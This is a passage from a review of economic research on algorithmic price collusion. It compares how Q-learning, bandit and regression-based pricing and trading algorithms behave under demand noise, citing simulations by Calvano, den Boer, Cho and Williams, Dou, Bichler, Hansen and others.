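- grim trigger, which charges the high price only if both sellers charged it in the previous period;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise.

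Only the last two strategies involve punishment. Under grim trigger, one low price ends cooperation for good, even if it was accidental, so such a strategy could not last in a market where random shocks regularly look like cheating. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both sellers respond to a low price by charging the low price for one period, and then return to the high price.

In 1,000 simulations, both sellers ended with win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of cases and with grim trigger in 2.4%. In another 3.6%, both ended up always charging the low price. The remaining 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. Across all simulations, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Even if prices were always high in the runs that ended with win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger, those runs could account for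 only about 43 percentage points of this. Much of the rest must have come from runs that did not end in equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues then construct two strategies that pass the forced-cut test without forming an equilibrium. Both sellers charge the low price after the first has undercut the second, and the high price in every other situation.

| Period | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
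| Before the forced cut | High | High |
| Forced cut | Low | High |
| Next period | Low | Low |
| Following period | High | High |

The table shows the expected pattern of a cut, a response and a recovery, and the cut is unprofitable for the first seller if its discount factor is above 0.27. But the second seller could undercut in every period, because the first seller would keep charging the high price. The forced-cut test misses this if researchers force only the first seller to cut its price. In this example, forcing the second seller to cut would reveal the problem immediately. Detecting it in more complicated strategies may require longer or permanent price changes, which den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing.

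They also object to the use of averages, because an average path with a price cut followed by retaliation and recovery doesn't show how many individual runs took that path. This criticism also applies to the study of imperfect monitoring. Calvano and colleagues report considerable variation among the learned strategies in that study, and the smooth relationship between price and output appears only after averaging over 1,000 sessions.

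### Random prices and slow learning

Q-learners discover punishments through exploration, which also makes those punishments less effective. If a rival often chooses prices at random, its next price depends less on what the seller does now, so undercutting is less risky. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when random choices occur in less than 51.5% of periods. For win-stay, lose-shift, the limit is 29.2%.

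In their simulations, exploration fell below these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. Sellers then had to find the high price together. If both currently charge the low price, the probability that they try the high price in the same period is 2.1% at period 12,308 but less than 0.01% at period 40,000. One joint trial is often not enough, and a seller that alone comes to prefer the high price earns little and may soon abandon it.

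Reducing exploration faster can therefore prevent collusion rather than speed it up. The share of simulations that ended in a punishing equilibrium fell from 46% to 16% when exploration declined ten times faster, and to 1% when it declined a hundred times faster. These experiments had no demand noise, so the low prices came from too little joint exploration rather than from difficulty observing the rival.

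The slow learning also makes it doubtful that firms would adopt the algorithm for its collusive profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the discounted total that the algorithm is supposed to maximise. In the main study, learning takes at least about 400,000 periods, and the sellers choose almost entirely at random during the first 165.

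Sellers that choose prices at random can still have a high profit gain index. In the main study, two such sellers earn an average of 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.338 at the joint-monopoly price. Their index is about 0.50, because most of the prices available to them are above the Nash price.

In the market with imperfect monitoring, two firms choosing at random among the original 15 outputs would have an index of 0.66, only slightly below the algorithms' 0.76. With the 27 outputs used for the larger shocks, random choices would give only 0.21, but the algorithms still reached 0.72. The simulations with larger shocks are therefore much stronger evidence that the algorithms had learned to restrict output.

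Training the algorithms before using them might avoid the long learning period. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired firms that had finished learning with new partners and stopped all exploration. The index dropped from about 75% to 40%, then rose above 60% within a few thousand periods as the firms adjusted to each other, much faster than the first time. This was an easy test because the new partners had learned in the same market with the same algorithm and settings. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from a training environment to the market.

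### What the reply settles

In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) defend the claim that collusion is genuine, but against a different criticism. They respond to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had also studied Q-learners that update only the price they charged. The reply attributes the difference between the studies to exploration, which can be random or mechanical, and reaffirms that sellers with random exploration learn genuinely collusive strategies.

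This rebuts the suggestion that high prices are always a side effect of updating one price at a time. It doesn't apply to den Boer and colleagues' later example, in which sellers do explore at random. To settle that, researchers would have to check in each run whether either seller could gain by changing its own strategy.

The study of imperfect monitoring offers some indirect evidence that punishments help keep output low. If they do, random demand should weaken collusion more when it hides the rival's output than when both outputs are visible. In the simulations with the larger shocks, the index was still 84% when firms saw both outputs but fell to 72% when they saw only the price.

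Part of this difference could also come from a failure to learn. A firm that sees only the price uses it to identify its situation, so demand shocks move the firm between situations at random and make the value of each one harder to learn. A firm that sees both outputs doesn't have this problem. The comparison is evidence that punishment plays a role, but it doesn't show how much of the high profit depends on punishment.

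### Deep learning and language-model sellers

Faster algorithms could make the timescale less of an obstacle. Frick's sellers use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with neural networks. Frick found effective punishments in only 36% of runs. High prices were more common, as in den Boer and colleagues' simulations. However, Frick's market had no demand noise, so the experiment does not show whether faster learners can tell weak demand from a rival's price cut.

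Tests under noisy demand are hard to find for sellers that set prices with deep learning or a language model, and results from Q-learning may not carry over to them. A Q-learning seller that remembers only one price can't count the periods of a price war, so it has to use the size of the war instead. An algorithm that receives a longer history could, in principle, count the periods. It could also wait for repeated low prices before responding, which would reduce accidental price wars but give a cheating rival more time to undercut it.

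Noise could also prolong high prices that do not depend on punishment, because it can hide the gain from undercutting, which may be tiny, as in Frick's other runs. Suppose the gain is 0.05% and random demand gives each period's profit a standard deviation of 5%. A seller that compares average profits would need about 80,000 observations at each price for the gain to be twice its standard error.

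## Models in which noise itself produces high prices or profits

In most of the models discussed so far, random shocks either lower prices or have no long-run effect on them. In two other models, noise can raise prices or profits. In one, a chance run of similar shocks moves prices from the Nash level almost to the joint-monopoly level. In the other, traders in a financial market make more money when noise is very strong than when it is moderate.

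### Sellers that estimate how a rival reacts

Cho and Williams, in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, study two sellers who know the demand formula and see each other's prices, but do not know how the other sets its price. Each seller fits a line to past prices by least squares:

rival's price = k + r × own price

It then charges the price that would maximise the current period's profit if this line were true. The slope r is the same regression coefficient as before, but these sellers interpret it as the rival's reaction. An r of 0 again leads to the Nash price and an r of 1 to the joint-monopoly price.

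In each period, each seller adds an independent, mean-zero shock to its target price. The shocks can represent deliberate experiments or changes in cost. Demand has no random term, and adding one would not affect the fitted lines, because the sellers fit them to prices alone.

The simulations use a = b = 1 and c = 0.7, so the Nash price is 0.77 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.67. The shocks have a variance of 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05. (One passage of the paper prints 0.025 instead.) The gain is the weight a seller gives to the newest observation when updating its estimates. With a gain of 0.01, an observation loses half its weight after 69 periods.

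Because the shocks are independent, the true value of r is 0 when target prices are steady. Cho and Williams prove that the Nash price is the only stable resting point. In the simulations, though, both prices repeatedly jumped close to the joint-monopoly level, stayed there for a while and then fell back.

### One episode of high prices

With a gain of 0.01, a fitted line is about as precise as an ordinary regression on 200 observations, so two unrelated prices typically give an r of about 0.07, positive or negative. Occasionally the two sellers' shocks happen to be high together and low together for long enough to produce a larger positive r, and an episode begins. Both sellers find the larger r at the same time because they calculate it from the same covariance.

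The table shows the target price that follows from each value of r when past prices have averaged 0.77.

| Estimated r | Target price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.67 |

If r reaches 0.3, each seller expects its rival to follow a price increase, so both raise their targets by 0.10. The next observation then contains two high prices, which raises r again. When r is 0.6, both targets are 0.28 above the old average. One period at those prices adds about 0.0008 to the weighted covariance, nearly a third of the variance from the shocks. r then approaches 1 quickly, and in the simulations the whole rise took only a few periods.

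The rise stops near the joint-monopoly price, because even an r of 1 gives sellers no reason to charge more. Once the targets stop moving, only the independent shocks move prices, and the data from the joint rise gradually count for less in the estimates of r. These estimates fall, and both sellers cut their prices slightly. One seller then makes a larger cut, while the other keeps its price high for a while before undercutting its rival, and prices return to the Nash level in steps. Small differences in the shocks determine which seller cuts first.

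These sellers maximise only the current period's profit, so the threat of a later price war could not deter them from cutting prices, even though on a chart their prices look like those of a cartel that breaks down in a price war.

### Why both sellers must estimate a reaction

Cho and Williams also give each seller a simpler model, in which the rival's price is a constant that the seller estimates from past prices. The seller calculates a price from each of the two models, takes a weighted average of them, and gradually shifts weight to the model with the higher average profit.

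Under the constant-price model, disturbances die out. If the rival's price seems to have risen by 0.1, the seller raises its own by 0.035, and the rival then raises its price by about 0.012. Chance can still move prices away from the Nash level, but it is as likely to lower them as to raise them, and large moves are very rare.

When both sellers used the constant-price model, each earned 0.5913 per period on average, almost exactly the Nash profit. When both estimated the rival's reaction, each earned 0.6796, a profit gain index of about 0.36. When only one did, both earned about 0.591. A seller therefore loses almost nothing by estimating a reaction when its rival does not, and gains a good deal when its rival does. Cho and Williams prove that in the long run both sellers put nearly all their weight on the reaction model.

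### When the episodes become rare

The average wait for an episode grows roughly as exp(S/gain), where S measures how unlikely the necessary run of shocks is. With a smaller gain, each observation moves the estimates less, so the shocks have to coincide for longer. The probabilities of each successive part of the run multiply, which makes the whole run much less likely. For example, if the average wait is 1,000 periods, halving the gain raises it to about a million. If the gain shrinks as one over the number of periods, which is equivalent to running an ordinary regression on the whole history, prices converge to the Nash level with probability 1.

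Slower learning therefore removes the episodes, but at a fixed gain they keep returning however long the market runs. Sellers have a good reason to keep the gain fixed if they think their rival's pricing changes over time. A retailer that fits its model to only the last few months of data is doing something similar. By contrast, Wu and Zeevi's sellers never discard old data, and their prices return to the Nash level if they keep experimenting.

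More exploration, in the form of larger price shocks, also makes the episodes rarer. The size of the shocks doesn't affect how large r gets by chance, because doubling them multiplies the covariance and the variance by the same factor. But a joint price rise stands out less clearly when the shocks are larger. In a simplified calculation from Cho and Williams's proof, which holds average prices fixed, a rise sustains itself once r passes about 0.03 with a shock variance of 0.0025, or about 0.31 with a variance of 0.025. Larger shocks also make prices stop further below the joint-monopoly level.

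These thresholds are only a rough guide, because values of r above 0.03 are common at a gain of 0.01, yet the episodes in one simulated series were about 2,000 periods apart. Cho and Williams add that episodes disappear as the number of sellers grows.

### Learning traders in a noisy market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies Q-learning in a financial market. In each period, two learning traders know what a short-lived asset will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the standard deviation of their total order is called the noise trading risk. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price, which rises with the total order from the learning traders and noise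 traders.

A learning trader's profit is its order size times the difference between the asset's value and its price. Large orders push the price towards the value, which reduces the other trader's profit, so traders collude by placing smaller orders. In the main version of the market, each unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002. If the asset is worth 1 more than usual, each trader orders about 167 units at the Nash outcome and 125 at the joint-monopoly outcome. The table gives a trader's expected profit.

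| | Rival orders 125 | Rival orders 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader orders 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Trader orders 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which a large order corresponds to a low price. Dou and colleagues let the traders choose among 15 order sizes and ran 1,000 simulations at each level of noise.

The profit gain index was about 0.75 at a noise trading risk of 0.1, fell as noise increased, and then rose to about 0.7 at a risk of 100. In contrast, Hansen and colleagues' UCB sellers set their lowest prices in the noisiest markets.

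### Price triggers when noise is low

In most simulations with a noise trading risk of up to about 3, the traders learned a strategy much like the price wars that firms learned in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. They placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value, and large orders after a bigger move.

To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order after learning had finished. An order equal to 0.25% of a learning trader's typical order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% triggered similar bursts of aggressive trading, which had mostly faded after two periods. The researchers also repeated the simulations with traders that could not remember the last price. The index dropped to zero, which shows that the high profits depended on the ability to react and is therefore stronger evidence than a forced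 deviation alone.

With more noise, a trader can learn less from the last price about what the other trader did. At a noise trading risk of 100, the traders did not react to the added orders.

### Over-pruning when noise is high

Above a noise trading risk of about 20, the traders still placed small orders, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. When large orders do badly by chance, the algorithm stops trying them, so its estimate for them stays too low.

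Suppose both traders order 167 units at a noise trading risk of 100, and both correctly estimate that this earns 55.6 and that ordering 125 would earn 52.1. For simplicity, they ignore future profits and use a learning rate of 0.1. The noise traders happen to buy 200 units, which raises the price by 0.4. Each learning trader loses 11 instead of earning 56, and its estimate for the 167-unit order falls from 55.6 to 48.9.

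Both traders therefore switch to the small order, and they switch together because the noise order changed the price for both. Each now earns 62.5 on average, which makes the small order look even better. The large order would earn 69.4 against a rival that orders 125, but neither trader tries it, so its estimated profit stays at 48.9.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 200 units, the estimate for the large order would have risen to 62.2. Both traders would have kept placing the large order, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards 55.6.

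An unlucky price change can also hurt the small order, but the same change costs a trader a quarter less on 125 units than on 167. Over many periods, the large order is therefore more likely to end up with a very low estimate. Dou and colleagues describe the algorithm as in effect averse to risk, although its formula contains no such preference.

When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place larger orders for one period at high noise, its profit rose and its rival's fell. The rival did not respond, and the first trader went back to small orders. The traders' high profits are therefore not supported by a threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

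They also prove that such mistaken beliefs can support any order size from the joint-monopoly level up to, but not including, the Nash level, whatever the amount of noise. This shows that high profits are possible but not how high they will be, so the profit levels come from the simulations alone. The next table shows who gained and who lost on average per period.

| Noise trading risk | Each learning trader | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
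|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The learning traders' profits hardly changed, even though at the highest noise level all of the money came from noise traders.

### Whether better learning removes the bias

Slower learning removes most of this effect. At a noise trading risk of 100, the index was between 0.8 and 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, but between 0.1 and 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.001. At the lower rate, the unlucky noise order in the example would have reduced the estimate by only 0.07, which is far too little to make the traders switch.

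The learning rate's effect on price triggers also depends on how quickly exploration fades. At low noise, a learning rate of 0.001 still gave an index of 0.8 when exploration faded slowly enough, but only 0.2 when it faded quickly.

Longer exploration made little difference to over-pruning at a given learning rate. In the main simulations, the traders tried each order at random more than a million times, but exploration eventually faded to almost nothing, and the effect of a bad draw after that point was never corrected. Dou and colleagues did not test exploration that never stops. In the example, about ten more trials of the large order would, on average, lift its estimate above 62.5 again. That might not restore competition permanently, since Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners kept returning to high prices even though they never stopped exploring.

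A longer horizon does not help either once exploration has ended. Dou and colleagues ran every simulation until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods in total. Learning in a live market would take far too long, and they point out that trading firms often train such algorithms in simulated markets first.

A trader also has a reason to abandon fast learning. When both traders used a learning rate of 0.1 at high noise, each had an index of about 0.8. If one switched to 0.001, its index rose to about 1.2 and its rival's fell to 0.1. If both switched, both ended at about 0.2. Dou and colleagues also let the algorithms learn their own learning rates, and found that they could settle on high rates that kept profits high. But a human developer comparing two versions of the software might well choose the slower learner.

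### What carries over to retail pricing

The asymmetry between good and bad luck should appear wherever a seller uses a fixed learning rate and eventually stops exploring. Whether it raises prices depends on which action's profit varies more. In the trading market, the competitive action's profit varies more because the order is larger and a random change in the price affects every unit.

In a shop, profit can instead be noisier at the high price. This happens if random demand adds or removes a fixed number of sales, and over-pruning would then tend to eliminate the high price. If demand rises or falls by a percentage, a seller that undercuts its rival has the noisier profit because its expected profit is higher (0.24 instead of 0.192 in the two-price example). The bias could then protect high prices. Where the error is equally large at every price, as in Hansen and colleagues' model, the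 bias favours neither high nor low prices.

Noise in a financial market also reaches both learning traders through a single price, which helps them switch at the same time. But random changes in a shop's sales may be unrelated to those in its rival's, in which case one seller may stop undercutting while the other continues.

One of Dou and colleagues' results is specific to trading. When information-insensitive investors are scarce, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring what the learning traders know. The learning traders have to trade cautiously to protect that knowledge, even when they compete, so noise traders cause most of the price movements. Price triggers then fail and over-pruning replaces them, even at a noise trading risk of 0.1. A retailer's profit doesn't depend on hiding what it knows from whoever sets the price, so a low level of noise trading in a financial market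 is not equivalent to predictable demand in a shop.

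## How the market model and the form of noise change the result

Studies of learning sellers often differ in algorithm, demand formula and noise at once, so it is hard to tell which of these causes a difference in prices. Bichler and colleagues kept the algorithms the same and changed the market. They tested tuned UCB, epsilon-greedy, Exp3 with a constant exploration rate, and Thompson sampling. A seller using Thompson sampling estimates each price's profit and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each period, it randomly draws a plausible profit for each price and charges the price with the highest draw. Its choices become less random as more data reduce the uncertainty.

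### The same algorithms in five markets

Each market had two sellers and one of three kinds of demand. Under all-or-nothing demand, the seller with the lower price served every customer, and sellers with equal prices shared them. The linear market, also used by Hansen and colleagues, had a Nash price of 0.4 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.8. In the logit market, customers could also buy nothing. Two further markets, one linear and one logit, had sellers with different costs. In the linear one, one seller's cost per unit was 0.2 and the other's was zero, so their Nash prices were about 0.51 and 0.44.

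Each seller chose among 21 evenly spaced prices. Bichler and colleagues ran every pairing ten times, for 250,000 periods each time, then rescaled the final prices so that the Nash price was 0 and the joint-monopoly price was 1.

| Pair of algorithms | Final prices |
|---|---|
| Tuned UCB against itself | Above Nash in all five markets, with large differences between runs |
| Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling or Exp3 against itself | Close to Nash |
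| Tuned UCB against epsilon-greedy | Slightly above Nash |
| Other mixed pairs of these four | Close to Nash |
| Tuned UCB against untuned UCB (logit only) | Noticeably above Nash |

Profits in these runs contained no random error. For two UCB sellers, the only randomness came from breaking ties, and nearly all ties occurred at the start. The runs therefore differed almost only in the order in which the sellers first tried the 21 prices, yet they ended at very different price levels. Prices also rose and fell erratically within each run.

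The experiments use perfectly predictable demand, so they do not show how these algorithms respond to noise. The convergence theorem for mean-based algorithms does allow noisy profits.

When UCB sellers had unequal costs, their prices still ended above Nash, even though their records could not stay identical as they do in Hansen and colleagues' theorem, because sellers with different costs earn different profits at the same price. Prices were also high even though these UCB sellers never eliminated a price, whereas the sellers in Hansen and colleagues' main simulations could.

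UCB prices were highest, relative to the benchmarks, under all-or-nothing demand, probably because sellers there gain much more from matching at a high price. On the grid used, each seller earns about 0.125 at the joint-monopoly price and 0.024 at the Nash price. In the linear market, the joint-monopoly profit is only a third higher than the Nash profit.

However, all-or-nothing demand does not produce high prices with every algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers with seven possible prices, all-or-nothing demand and no demand noise. Each seller's designer chose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, aiming for the highest average profit over 40,000 periods, including the time spent learning. Only one pair of settings gave neither designer a reason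 to change, and it produced prices that fluctuated only slightly above the competitive level. In every pair with the highest joint profits, the two sellers had different settings, so identical software does not always lead to the highest prices.

### More sellers and more complicated markets

Bichler and colleagues also increased the number of sellers in the linear market from two to ten. Their demand formula uses the average of the rivals' prices, which keeps the Nash price at 0.4 and the joint-monopoly price at 0.8 for any number of sellers. Any change in prices as sellers are added therefore comes from the learning.

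Prices among UCB sellers fell towards the Nash level as the number of sellers grew, but stayed above it even with ten. Switching one UCB seller to a different algorithm lowered prices further, but not to the competitive level. In a market of ten sellers split between UCB and Exp3, prices exceeded the Nash level only when most of the sellers used UCB. Prices among sellers using the other algorithms stayed competitive at every market size.

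Convergence took longer when one seller had the market to itself for the first fifth of the run. With either Exp3 or Thompson sampling, the incumbent learned a high price, then began to cut it when a rival arrived. Prices had still not fallen all the way to the Nash level with either algorithm by the end of the 250,000 periods. The convergence theorem gives no estimate of how long the monopoly data will keep prices up.

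The most detailed market imitated the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products sold by five firms. Each product had its own algorithm, which received the combined profit of all its firm's products. With Exp3, prices rose steeply and then declined steadily over 500,000 periods, faster in one of the two simulated cities than in the other. With Thompson sampling, about half of the runs in one city ended with high prices. Bichler and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the number of products, because 23 other prices keep changing while each algorithm evaluates its own. This noise comes from the other algorithms' experiments rather than from demand, and it delays the fall in prices. When each algorithm received only its own product's profit, prices quickly became competitive.

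### What two-price models leave out

The demand formula affects how well a two-price prisoner's dilemma represents a market. The table compares three responses to a rival charging the high price: matching it, cutting to the Nash price, and making the most profitable cut available. The high price is the joint-monopoly price in the first three rows and the highest allowed price, 10, in the last row.

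| Market | Profit from matching | Profit from cutting to the Nash price | Profit from the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.256, at 0.53 |
| Hansen and colleagues' logit market | 0.293 | 0.317 | 0.360, at 0.57 |
| All-or-nothing, 21 prices | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.245, at 0.43 |
| Douglas and colleagues' logit market | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.2, at 8.2 |

In the last two markets, a seller whose rival charges the high price earns less by cutting to the Nash price than by matching the rival. If those were the only two prices in the model, the high price would therefore also be a Nash price, and a seller that learned perfectly could keep charging it. When sellers have more prices to choose from, a small cut raises profit sharply. Under all-or-nothing demand, cutting the price by one step on the grid nearly doubles profit.

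Extra prices also make two UCB sellers less likely to begin with the same records. After each seller has tried every price once in random order, their records always match if there are two prices. They match in four of the six possible pairings with three prices, in about one case in 400 with ten, and almost never with 21.

A fine price grid also makes profits at neighboring prices nearly equal. When two sellers in the linear market match prices, each earns 0.192 at a price of 0.80 and 0.19125 at 0.75. At an SNR of 10, a seller would need about 47,000 trials of each price for this difference to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 12 trials for the difference between matched prices of 0.80 and 0.40. Even sellers that match perfectly may therefore move between prices near the monopoly level for a long time, which could explain some of the erratic movement in Bichler and colleagues'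 runs. For the same reason, a final price slightly below the monopoly level, as UCB sellers reach in Hansen and colleagues' most predictable market, is weak evidence of whether sellers have stopped matching.

### Logit demand and the Gittins index under noise

Hansen and colleagues repeated their simulations with two changes, made separately. In one version, they replaced linear demand with logit demand, choosing the formula to keep the Nash and joint-monopoly prices at 0.4 and 0.8. In the other, they kept linear demand but replaced UCB with the Gittins index, which scores each price by the value of continuing to try it, and ran the simulations for 200,000 periods instead of 2 million. The table shows median prices.

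| SNR | UCB, logit demand: two sellers | UCB, logit demand: single owner | Gittins index, linear demand: two sellers | Gittins index, linear demand: single owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 1/5 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 1/2.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
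| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Prices rise as demand becomes more predictable in both the logit and linear markets, but at very different noise levels. At an SNR of 1/2.5, UCB sellers reach 0.69 with logit demand and 0.48 with linear demand. Much of this difference comes from how Hansen and colleagues measure noise. Their SNR sets the size of the error without adjusting for the profits at stake. Moving from two low prices to two high ones raises a seller's profit by 0.103 in the logit market and by 0.048 in the linear one, so the same error is less than half as large relative to that gain with logit demand. After adjusting for this, an SNR of 1/2.5 in the logit market corresponds to about 0.86 in the linear market, where sellers reach 0.64 at an SNR of 1.

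In the logit market, sellers also need to match less often for the high price to have the better average. If they match equally often at both prices, the threshold is 68% of the time, compared with 83% in the linear market.

With the Gittins index, prices stay near the Nash level until the SNR exceeds 1. At an SNR of 1, a single owner already finds a price of 0.78, so poor data cannot explain why two sellers charge only 0.45. So no single noise level separates competitive from supra-competitive prices, even among algorithms of the same general type.

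Douglas and colleagues tested a logit market in which every customer must buy from one of the sellers. Each unit costs the seller 1, the Nash price is 3, and sellers choose among 100 prices from 0 to 10. If sellers could charge more than 10, their combined profit could keep growing. Douglas and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times, for 100,000 periods per run, with and without normally distributed errors in the sellers' market shares.

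Without noise, UCB sellers charged the maximum price, but with noise they generally charged less than explore-then-commit sellers. Epsilon-greedy sellers tended to end near the Nash price. Sellers whose random experiments became rarer over time ended at higher prices, especially when the decline was slow, and explore-then-commit sellers ended at higher prices after a shorter exploration phase. The ranking of the algorithms thus largely agrees with the two-price theory. The level of the noise-free UCB price is less informative, since two sellers who both charge the maximum earn 4.5 times the Nash profit and a different maximum would have produced a different price.

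### Where the noise enters

The noise in Hansen and colleagues' model is the same size at every price, but noise in sales or market share makes profit noisier at high prices because it is multiplied by the margin. In Douglas and colleagues' market, the margin is 9 at the highest price, 10, and 2 at the Nash price, so profit is 4.5 times as noisy at the highest price. In the two-price example, a seller with noisy sales would need four times as many trials at 0.8 as at 0.4 to estimate both average profits equally well. Unlike untuned UCB, tuned UCB partly adapts to this difference in noise through its bonus.

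Studies also differ in the shape of the errors. Hansen and colleagues use a uniform error with fixed limits, whereas a normal error can be arbitrarily large. One extreme result has little effect on an algorithm that averages all its data, but it has more effect on a Q-learner with a constant learning rate or a UCB seller that eliminates prices. Normal errors can still satisfy the conditions of Bichler and colleagues' theorem because their variance is finite.

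Most models also draw the noise independently each period from the same distribution. Real demand has seasons, trends and slumps, and a seller that tests a high price during a slump will attribute the low sales to the price. More observations from the same slump do not correct this mistake. Calvano and colleagues simulated persistent shocks, but their sellers set prices based on the previous period's prices, so the result does not show how a bandit would react to a long slump.

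### Customers per pricing period

Noise also depends on how often a seller changes its price. Hansen and colleagues mention that a period could be fifteen minutes or 100 customers. These can imply very different signal-to-noise ratios.

Suppose customers arrive independently and a seller makes λ sales per period on average when both sellers charge 0.8. If sales vary only because arrivals are random, their standard deviation is √λ, or 1/√λ as a share of the average. In Hansen and colleagues' units, the average profit is 0.192, so the standard deviation of profit is 0.192/√λ. A uniform error has a standard deviation of 0.577/SNR. Setting the two equal gives

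SNR ≈ 3√λ

| Average sales per period | Equivalent SNR |
|---|---|
| 1 in 900 periods | 1/10 |
| 1 in 9 periods | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 |

A product that sells about once every nine days has an SNR of about 1/10 if the seller changes its price every fifteen minutes. With one price per day, each observation combines 96 fifteen-minute periods, and the SNR rises by a factor of √96 to about 1. With one price per week, it is about 2.6. If each period instead covers 100 customers, and 24 of them buy from each seller at a price of 0.8, the SNR is about 17, so demand is more predictable than in any of Hansen and colleagues' main simulations. These figures are upper limits, because weather, advertising and other causes add variation that longer periods may not average out.

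Longer periods combine the same sales into fewer, more precise observations, so a seller gets no more information per year. An algorithm that averages all its data will form about equally accurate estimates either way. For UCB sellers, however, the precision of the first few observations affects whether they make the same early choices. Pricing daily instead of every fifteen minutes could therefore move them from competitive towards monopoly prices without any change in demand. Hansen and colleagues' simulations do not test this directly, since they vary the error while keeping the number of periods fixed.

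### Shocks common to both sellers

Shocks that affect both sellers equally cannot separate UCB sellers with identical records, but real shocks may be only partly shared. If two errors each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.9 reduces this standard deviation to 32% of its value under independent errors. This calculation suggests that two UCB sellers charging the same price at an SNR of 1 would then drift apart about as slowly as sellers with independent errors at an SNR of 3.2.

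If the sellers faced exactly the same shocks and started with identical records, they would behave like Hansen and colleagues' UCB seller paired with a price matcher. Noise would slow their learning but would not bring their prices down to the competitive level.

Common shocks can preserve price matching more easily than they create it. If one seller charges 0.8 and the other 0.4 on a busy day, the shock raises the first seller's average for the high price and the second seller's average for the low one, which pushes their preferences apart. Sellers that choose among many prices start with different records, so they would have to begin matching before common shocks could help them.

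This argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, because Hansen and colleagues' published simulations use only separate errors for each seller. Common shocks coordinate some other learners, such as the traders in Dou and colleagues' market, but they make no difference to Baek and colleagues' line-fitting sellers once there are enough data. A direct test for UCB would keep the size of the errors fixed and vary only their correlation.

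### The main studies compared

The table groups the studies by the kind of noise they include.

| Study | Algorithm | Market | Noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bichler and colleagues, simulations | UCB | All-or-nothing, linear, logit | None | Above Nash when all sellers use UCB |
| Bichler and colleagues, simulations | Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling, Exp3 | All-or-nothing, linear, logit | None | Near Nash with two sellers |
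| Carissimo and colleagues | Q-learning, each seller tuned for its own profit | All-or-nothing | None | Slightly above competitive |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Q-learning without memory | Two-action investment game | None | Long spells of cooperation when its gains are large |
| Cho and Williams | Least-squares estimate of the rival's reaction | Linear | None in demand; random shocks to prices | Repeated jumps from Nash to near monopoly |
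| Hansen and colleagues | UCB, Gittins index | Linear; logit for UCB | Independent errors in profit | Well above Nash at low noise, closer to Nash at high noise |
| Hansen and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy | Linear | Independent errors in profit | Near Nash at every noise level |
| Douglas and colleagues | UCB | Logit with a price limit | Normal errors in market share | Highest price without noise; lower and scattered with it |
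| Bichler and colleagues, theorem | Mean-based | All-or-nothing, linear, logit | Errors in profit, independent over time | Nash or nearby |
| Baek and colleagues | Estimate-then-optimize after one exploration phase | Linear | Unpredictable shocks to sales | Often above Nash; noise has no effect with enough data |
| Wu and Zeevi | Estimate-then-optimize with continued experiments | Linear | Independent shocks to sales | Nash if experiments persist; many possible prices if they shrink |
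| Light and Wang | Estimate-then-optimize on separate batches | Linear, logit | Shocks to sales, possibly common | Nash with independent experiments; higher with positively correlated ones |
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning with memory | Two firms choosing output | Common shocks that can hide the rival's output | Profit gain index of 0.90 without shocks, 0.72 with large ones |
| Ye | Q-learning | Price competition | Demand shocks seen in advance | Constant supra-competitive price when sellers are patient |
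| Dou and colleagues | Q-learning with memory | Financial trading | Common random orders | High profits at low and very high noise, lower in between |

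## Evidence from real markets

In a real market, researchers have to estimate the Nash price and the noise level, whereas in a simulation they know the price and choose the noise level. The Nash price depends on costs and on how customers respond to every seller's price, and sellers rarely publish either. Noise is even harder to estimate because it depends on what each seller knows. A rush of orders before a holiday is noise to a seller whose software ignores the calendar, but not to a seller who plans for it.

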